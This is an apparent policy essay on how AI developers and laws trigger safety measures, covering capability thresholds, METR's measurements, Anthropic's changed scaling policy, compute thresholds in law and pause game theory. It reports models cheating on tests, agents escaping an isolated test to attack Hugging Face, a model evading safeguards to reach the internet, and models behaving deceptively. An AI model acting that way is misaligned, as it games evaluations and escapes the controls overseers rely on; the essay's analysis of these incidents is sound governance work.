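The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the middle figure has such a wide interval. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so it used its discretion and judged the model by other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

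A trigger set at 50 hours would not have fired under METR's standard method, but it would have under either of the others. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but it is a dangerous default for a safety trigger because the more a model cheats, the less capable it appears. Counting every cheat as a success would probably overstate the model's capability, since finding a loophole in a test doesn't show that the model could have done the task.

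Somebody has to choose the scoring rule before seeing the results. A cautious rule would treat heavy cheating as a failed measurement, and therefore as a reason for stronger safeguards until testers can repeat the measurement. This would also give the developer a reason to fix the cheating. Testers can make tests more like real use and compare several kinds of evidence, though more capable models may keep making both harder.

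### Easier to enforce, easier to aim at

Publishing an exact threshold helps outsiders catch a company that ignores it. Google DeepMind's earlier benchmark of twice the 2020–2024 rate gave critics something to measure, whereas experts could argue for years about what counts as "substantial" acceleration. But when the threshold is exact, everyone also knows what to avoid. Karnofsky warns that when staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may work hard to follow its wording while ignoring its purpose.

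A company can exploit even a small gap in a precise rule. Suppose a model's true score is slightly above the threshold, but random variation puts 30% of test runs below it. If the company can run the test five times and report any one result, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one score below the threshold. Fixing the number of runs beforehand and using their average closes that gap, but other gaps may be harder to spot.

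In 2024, Anthropic moved away from naming exact tests in advance and instead required a case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off needless alarms. The change makes gaming harder, because a weak test no longer helps a company that has to prove the ability is absent. But somebody has to decide whether the proof is good enough, and at Anthropic that was the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

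Examination boards handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and pass mark but keeping the questions secret. An AI trigger could work the same way, with a public threshold and private tests that an outside body changes often. Neither the company nor the model could then prepare for particular questions. But the public couldn't check the questions either, so it would have to trust the examiner, and it doesn't yet have good reason to trust one that needs the company's permission to publish.

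## Have AI safeguards been activated by thresholds or by decisions?

Safeguards have been activated both by thresholds and by decisions, but the two have led to different measures. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI several times strengthened a model's safeguards because the model had reached, or might have reached, a level they had defined in advance. Most of the more disruptive steps, such as halting training or shelving a release, were decisions that no threshold required.

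### How current policies link levels to safeguards

METR reviewed 12 published safety policies in 2025. It counted nine that contained capability thresholds, nine that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set conditions for halting development, figures that Anterola and colleagues cite.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each danger it tracks, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many of the best-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. An internal group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. Axios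 reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may change.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one cyber level. A model reaches it if it adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues think this level and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same harm. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at either of the other companies.

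Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold and safeguards for later. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the category. Under that version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, keeps its existing safeguards, and gives senior executives and the board a chance to block big advances in capability. It no longer promises to stop work on a dangerous model when a competitor has released a similar one, as City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. By August the company had updated its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical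 weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

### The record

In the table, a level counts as fixed in advance if the company had published it before it judged the model.

| Date | Case | Level fixed in advance? | Who declared or decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Yes, for help with weapons | Anthropic, which could not rule it out | Release with stronger filters and security |
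| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Yes, High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI, as a precaution | Release with High safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, High in cyber | OpenAI, as a precaution | Release with High safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No cyber level | Anthropic | Access for selected organisations only |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Yes, High in cyber | OpenAI | General release with High safeguards |
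| July–August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | No | OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training, and a longer hold on its largest run |
| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, Critical in cyber | OpenAI, first as a possibility and then as a finding | Pause in some internal work, then a restricted release |
| September 2026 | Model gains unauthorised internet access | No | OpenAI | Pause in training and evaluation of most of its capable models |
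| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | No published level | OpenAI | October release shelved |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | No | Anthropic | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks |

### Acting on doubt

Anthropic's threshold for Claude Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it hadn't established whether the model had this ability. It could rule the ability out for earlier models but not for this one, so it added filters that screen conversations for weapons-related requests and made the model harder to steal.

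OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can do tasks on a computer, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

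In each of these cases, staff activated the safeguards because they judged that the evidence had come too close to a level the company had described in words, not because a measurement had crossed a number. The policies had already matched these dangers with safeguards, so nobody had to invent one in the week before a launch or argue about whether the danger deserved one.

The response also placed a fairly small burden on the developers. Each of the three models came out on the day its developer announced the precaution, so the declaration caused no delay that outsiders could see. The precautions did require money and staff time, and the filters must have blocked some harmless questions from biologists. Still, companies will find it much easier to add a filter when in doubt than to cancel a launch, so these cases are weak evidence of what they would do when a threshold requires more.

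GPT-6 Astra is a harder test because it involved Critical, OpenAI's highest level. The April 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased Astra was Critical in cyber, and Reuters reported that the company had paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later, it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

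This is the best example so far of a threshold interrupting profitable work. OpenAI acted on a suspicion 25 days before the formal declaration, and its own staff bore the inconvenience. But the company also decided which controls were strong enough for work to continue, and customers began to get the model as a restricted product two days after it was declared Critical, the highest level in the policy.

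### Two similar models in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues argue that companies can respond very differently to models of similar ability, and compare two models from April 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers, with safeguards for the High level.

Their argument rests partly on how often each model completed the simulated 32-step network attack, but their counts differ from those of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the tests. In its reports that April, the Institute recorded three complete attacks in ten attempts for Mythos Preview and two in ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates run from about 7% to 65% and from about 3% to 56%. These results can't show that either model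 was better at hacking, so the comparison still holds on the Institute's figures.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold but chose to restrict its model, while OpenAI applied the safeguards tied to its threshold and released its model widely. One possible explanation for the stricter response without a threshold is that a written requirement makes it easier for people inside a company to resist calls for more caution, because they can say they have already complied. Two cases can't establish this, and other factors may also have mattered. Anthropic's model came first, so the company had less evidence about how attackers would use such abilities, and a company short of computing power has less to lose by limiting its customers.

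Whatever the reason, Anthropic's restraint is of limited use as a precedent. No published threshold required it, so outsiders couldn't have predicted it, and they couldn't have cited a broken promise if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

### Pauses that no threshold started

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be working inside an isolated test. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of this training stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

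OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, Business Standard reports. The company acknowledged that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. That month it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

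Capability thresholds would probably not have triggered any of these measures, because they are based on what a model can do, and OpenAI was responding to what its models had done, or might do, against instructions. A suitable trigger would have had to track failures of control, for example by counting serious escapes from a test environment and activating at the first one.

Such a trigger might have saved time in the summer. OpenAI announced its first pause 29 days after it traced the attack to its own agents, although it had moved to contain them at once. In September it took only a few days. The company may have learned from July, or the decision may have been easier because senators and journalists were already watching. Hugging Face had made the July attack public before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. Donors to Somalia in 2011 also found money quickly once everyone could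 see the disaster. Discretion that depends on public attention is least reliable when only the company can see the danger.

Without a written trigger, it is also hard to tell which event led to the September pause. Business Standard linked it to the model that reached the internet, but the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also didn't publish a test for ending the pause. It said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the restart is as discretionary as the pause. The flood planners in Bangladesh, by contrast, had written down the date on which agencies would have to return unspent money.

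Anthropic's delay is different because nothing had visibly gone wrong. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to gain time for work on security and alignment (making a model's aims match its developer's). According to Business Standard, he stressed that neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. The same day, he announced an experimental 14-day wait before using new frontier models in research to improve their successors.

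This is evidence against the simplest form of the argument that companies restrain themselves only when a rule or a scandal forces them to. But it is a small and recent example, and Anthropic chose its timing and length. Six weeks may be plenty or far too little for the security work, but without a stated condition for starting, outsiders can judge only the dates and duration.

### Had Anthropic's research sped up twofold?

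Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closest to a numerical trigger. It concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, and the company's own estimates came very near a doubling during 2026.

An outside reviewer doubted the assessment before the measurements neared the threshold. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which addressed the danger of models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

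In August Anthropic again concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less sure than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. Anthropic expressed even less confidence in a private version of the August report. The central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

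In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. On 5 November, METR published two documents based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

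| Date | Who estimated it | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026, public report | Anthropic | Less than 2 |
| August 2026, private report | Anthropic | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| September 2026, system card | Anthropic | At least 1.5, with no sustained doubling |
| November 2026, overall judgement | METR | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| November 2026, benchmark index | METR | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |

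Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes the September estimate and METR's figures. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The last row comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests.

These estimates conflict less than the headlines suggested. If the threshold is 2, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 means the odds that Anthropic had crossed it are roughly even. The result also depends on which models the analysts include. Mowshowitz notes that the benchmark estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier system card and rose to 1.9 with newer internal models, which the public can't test.

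The definition of acceleration matters as much as the data. Anthropic's August claim compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas METR's index measures acceleration from any cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra progress, an overall rate of 1.9 includes 0.54 from AI, so AI alone has made progress only about 1.5 times as fast. An earlier baseline, however, would produce a larger multiple, because progress had already sped up by 2024.

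Anthropic's staff reported far bigger gains than either organisation estimated. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If those answers were used as the index, the trigger would have been met long ago. But METR found them hard to interpret, and if staff really did 12 times as much useful work while the company's models improved only twice as fast, most of that work would have to be lost somewhere.

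### Did any threshold count as reached?

Officially, no threshold had been reached when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR considered it plausible, however, that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

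Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. From her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. This was her own view, and the policy does not oblige Anthropic to act on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report in the following weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

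METR did much of what a calculation agent does for a catastrophe bond. It saw the data, including scores for unreleased models, and published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. The article also reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, so it deserves some credit for letting METR publish the finding.

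But METR couldn't declare that a threshold had been crossed, and the public couldn't check its work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep methods secret, but it means readers have to trust METR on a close call, whereas anyone could look up the pressure inside Hurricane Melissa.

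METR's answer also came late. It published its view of the July models 113 days after the date it was judging, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more. At twice the old pace, 113 days bring as much progress as about seven and a half months used to. A warning confirmed this late can still inform the next decision, but it can do little about the models that triggered it.

### Triggers in law

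Legislators have mostly avoided these arguments by choosing an index that a developer can calculate before it has a model to test. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would exceed that threshold.

The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

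This trigger is a presumption that a developer can rebut under Article 52. Along with its notification, the developer can submit evidence that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk despite its training compute. For example, it might show that a very large model does only one narrow kind of task well. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission rejects its arguments.

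The Commission can also classify a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and it can revise the threshold as technology changes. A developer can contest a false alarm, and the regulator can correct a missed event. Neither power belongs to the party that would profit from using it, whereas companies make the judgements in their own policies themselves.

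California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, set a threshold ten times higher and add a test of company size.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Size threshold for the main duties | None | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, test, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
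| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The state laws also define the catastrophes that a framework has to address, which Anterola and colleagues explain are events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This definition sets how bad an outcome developers have to plan for. It isn't a trigger for action, and developers choose the capability thresholds themselves.

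SB 53 does make those choices harder to abandon quietly. A large developer can still raise a threshold, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A compute threshold suits laws like these because crossing it leads only to tests, reports and security work. None of the three laws limits how fast models can improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. The same month, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers have safeguards in place before their systems pass successive levels of intelligence. Business Standard points out that there is still no agreed measure of how far beyond human ability a system can go before restrictions should apply.

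## Should an AI developer bind itself in advance when its rivals do not?

No law limits how fast models may improve, so the main restraint on a developer is its own promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, made the case for them in the Carnegie Endowment primer. He argued that people who disagreed sharply about whether AI was close to being dangerous could still agree on what a developer should do if a dangerous ability appeared. Someone who expected such an ability within a year would expect the commitment to require strong safeguards soon, while someone who thought it would never come would expect little more than testing.

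His main example concerns weapons. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give a college-educated person without relevant expertise a chance of perhaps more than 10% of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, given about $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice, and has to store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it. A sceptic can agree to this without accepting that any of today's models has reached the threshold.

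In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared the first safety commitments to a minimum viable product, which a company releases early to find out what is wrong with it. He expected them to be vague, thinly justified and often revised. That is a sensible way to learn in a young field, but it weakens the commitments as a restraint. A company can plan around a commitment it expects to rewrite, but its rivals and the public can't rely on it.

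### What Anthropic withdrew

This tension became public in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic had called earlier versions of the policy a public commitment.

Those versions always contained an exception, though, and Williams and Freund describe how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have acknowledged the danger, including from its own models, and pressed the US government to act.

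Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to start from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals lagged behind. Under version 3.0, Anthropic keeps its current safeguards and will add much stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The most demanding measures, such as security that could keep out a hostile state, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better at a similar cost.

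The company replaced the pause with risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must explain in the reports why it decided to go ahead with its models. If the explanation depends partly on its models adding little to the danger from other developers' models, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The roadmap lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress.

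### Why Anthropic says it had to change

The main defence is that one developer pausing alone wouldn't make anyone safer. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that less responsible developers would take the lead and that it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

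He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't show that the danger is low, but those results don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that paused over such inconclusive evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

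The other part of the defence is that rigid promises distorted planning. Many people took the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought could happen within two years. A report by RAND, a research institute, had concluded that the highest security level it defined was "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought meeting such a standard in time could mean pausing for years, so staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements that would fall short. He also worries that the focus on model theft led the company to neglect more ordinary security.

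Anthropic's experience with the lower threshold suggests that a company can achieve something by binding itself alone, at least when it can keep the promise whatever its rivals do. The company credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and Karnofsky believes it wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something like that policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

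### What the critics say

Critics reply that a promise isn't a commitment if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's promise, and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies and with governments harder to reach. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When someone complained in an online discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that they were very clear and pointed to the word "commit" in the policy.

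The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz says essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would. He also credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of on the day it wanted to release a dangerous model.

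That timing counts in Anthropic's favour, since it hadn't yet declared that any of the higher thresholds had been crossed. But it changed the policy because it expected the promise to become very burdensome to keep, which is when a commitment is supposed to matter. In Lohmann's terms, the penalty for breaking the promise was too small. Anthropic suffered some bad headlines and lost some people's trust, and judged this better than keeping the promise.

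Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They compare three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last because they had already thought a real pause unlikely and consider honesty better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding comparable reports.

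In their most useful criticism, they accept Anthropic's reasoning but argue that the company should do more. If no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have promised things that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability.

Another response is to propose "retroactive" if-then commitments. Developers would ask what they would have promised in 2020, before they knew how things would turn out, and act as though they had promised it. Someone writing a commitment then might well have called for a pause if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so on this argument companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies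 have put them in place.

Writing a list today of events that should trigger a pause is a good way to notice how far people's standards have moved. It fails as a commitment because the writer already knows which events have happened and can choose the ones that lead to a pause. Karnofsky's compromise worked because people agreed to the condition before they knew whether it would be met. It is fairer to hold companies to the promises they published in 2023 than to a list written today.

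### How a conditional promise changes the choice

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each built a model that reaches the same capability threshold. Each can pause or continue. In this invented table, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

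A does better by continuing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B continues, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each. This is a collective-action problem, because each developer's sensible choice leaves both worse off than if they had paused together and got 3 each. If A binds itself to pause regardless of what B does, B continues and gets 4, while A gets 0.

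Now suppose A promises to pause for as long as B does and to restart if B restarts. B can no longer get 4 by continuing, because A would continue too. B now gets 3 for pausing and 1 for continuing, so it pauses.

A developer can promise to adopt a safeguard first and drop it if rivals don't follow, which gives them an example to match. If every developer instead promises to add a safeguard only after the others have, they can all keep their promises without any of them adding it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is closer to this second kind of promise than the old policy was, except where Anthropic has a clear lead.

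A conditional promise also depends on seeing what the rival is doing. Let v be the chance that A discovers a secret restart before B gains a lead. Continuing in secret then brings B an average of v × 1 + (1 − v) × 4, or 4 − 3v. Pausing brings B 3, so it is the better choice only if v is more than a third. A more valuable lead requires better inspection. If a secret lead were worth 10 to B instead of 4, v would have to be more than about 78%.

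Inspectors would need to know whether B's model had reached the threshold, whether its safeguards worked, and whether B was still training models or using them in research. Electricity use shows that a data centre is busy, but not what it is doing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in September that voluntary standards would work better if companies gave outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators aren't getting full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

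Karnofsky doesn't think this kind of table describes today's industry. B may be in second place and expect a joint pause to keep it there. If pausing together is worth only 0.5 to B, it will continue no matter what A promises. A's conditional promise then does A no harm, because A continues too, but it doesn't produce a pause. A larger group has the same problem if its members have promised to pause only when everyone does, because one holdout releases the rest.

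In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a way of coordinating a global slowdown or pause, loosely modelled on arms control. Scientific American reports that it would need the leading developers to take part. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse.

The table also includes only the companies' gains. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He supports SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), whose supporters hope that a lone pause would shock governments into restraining everyone, in which case A would get more than 0. Williams and Freund also thought a pause could have been a credible signal, while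 Karnofsky expects that a pause would mostly encourage rivals and their investors.

There is little recent evidence on how rivals respond when one AI developer pauses. OpenAI paused in September amid calls for restraint from several company heads, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes. Google may have trained them before the pause, and a short pause by one company is a poor test of what a complete stop would do. Still, nothing so far suggests that rivals stop when one developer does. A developer therefore has good reason to bind itself unconditionally to safeguards it can maintain even if rivals do not, and to make any promise of a long pause depend on what others do.

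### A waiting period or a series of thresholds?

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for restraints that would bind everyone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law that slows the process by which models help to build their successors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out their proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*.

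| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment | Altman and Brockman's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | A new model that advances the frontier | A model reaching the next capability threshold |
| What the developer has to do | Keep the model out of work on more capable successors | The same, with safety work exempt | Show that its safeguards are sufficient |
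| How long it lasts | 60 to 90 days at first, and longer if an agency decides | 14 days | Until the developer has shown this |
| Who enforces it | The government | Anthropic | Not stated |

The waiting period is a fixed rule based mainly on the calendar. Nobody has to establish whether a model is dangerous, so a company doesn't avoid the delay by finding its model safe. A false alarm causes a delay of a known number of days. In these respects the rule resembles the 15-minute halt on American stock exchanges more than a capability threshold.

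Somebody still has to decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities, and a developer might split a large advance into several small ones that each fall short of that standard. It might also use an unfinished model for research before declaring training complete. Safety and capability work overlap too, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

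Altman and Brockman's standard would respond more closely to danger, but it needs the measurements that developers have struggled with. They favour thresholds based on perplexity alongside other tests, and think the first one should require developers to show that they can monitor their models. They give no number and don't say who would judge the evidence. They acknowledge that applying such standards will take some judgement. They also want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which Altman called a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

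Both proposals address the collective-action problem. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, and they complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. Three years later, OpenAI's leaders had not proposed a figure for that limit.

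### Too short, unverifiable or a gift to incumbents?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the best estimate of what the waiting period would do. Lifland models two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
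|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the legal waiting period applies to every small improvement from January 2027. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effects are small partly because a company can keep doing research with its older models while it waits.

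Häggström's simpler calculation gives a longer delay of 84 days, assuming that six more generations of models remain before people lose control and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. He considers even that hopelessly inadequate. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He would rather pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

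They are probably right that 14 days won't buy enough time to solve a hard research problem. The period is more useful as a test of whether a company can run such a rule at all, and Amodei has said it may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A longer wait required by law raises the collective-action problem again, this time between countries. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up roughly 30% to 80% of that lead.

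Tech Trenches mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check either of the company's delays. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and won't see the new run begin, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. The post does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A waiting period should be easier to check than a claim about danger, since an evaluator with access to the company's computing records could see which model ran which job. But somebody independent would still have to judge which research counts as safety work.

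Several critics objected that regulation favours incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce them. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) had already argued, in response to his September essay, that large firms absorb compliance costs more easily. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" in 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts his prediction in August 2026 that compulsory testing would leave models waiting for approval.

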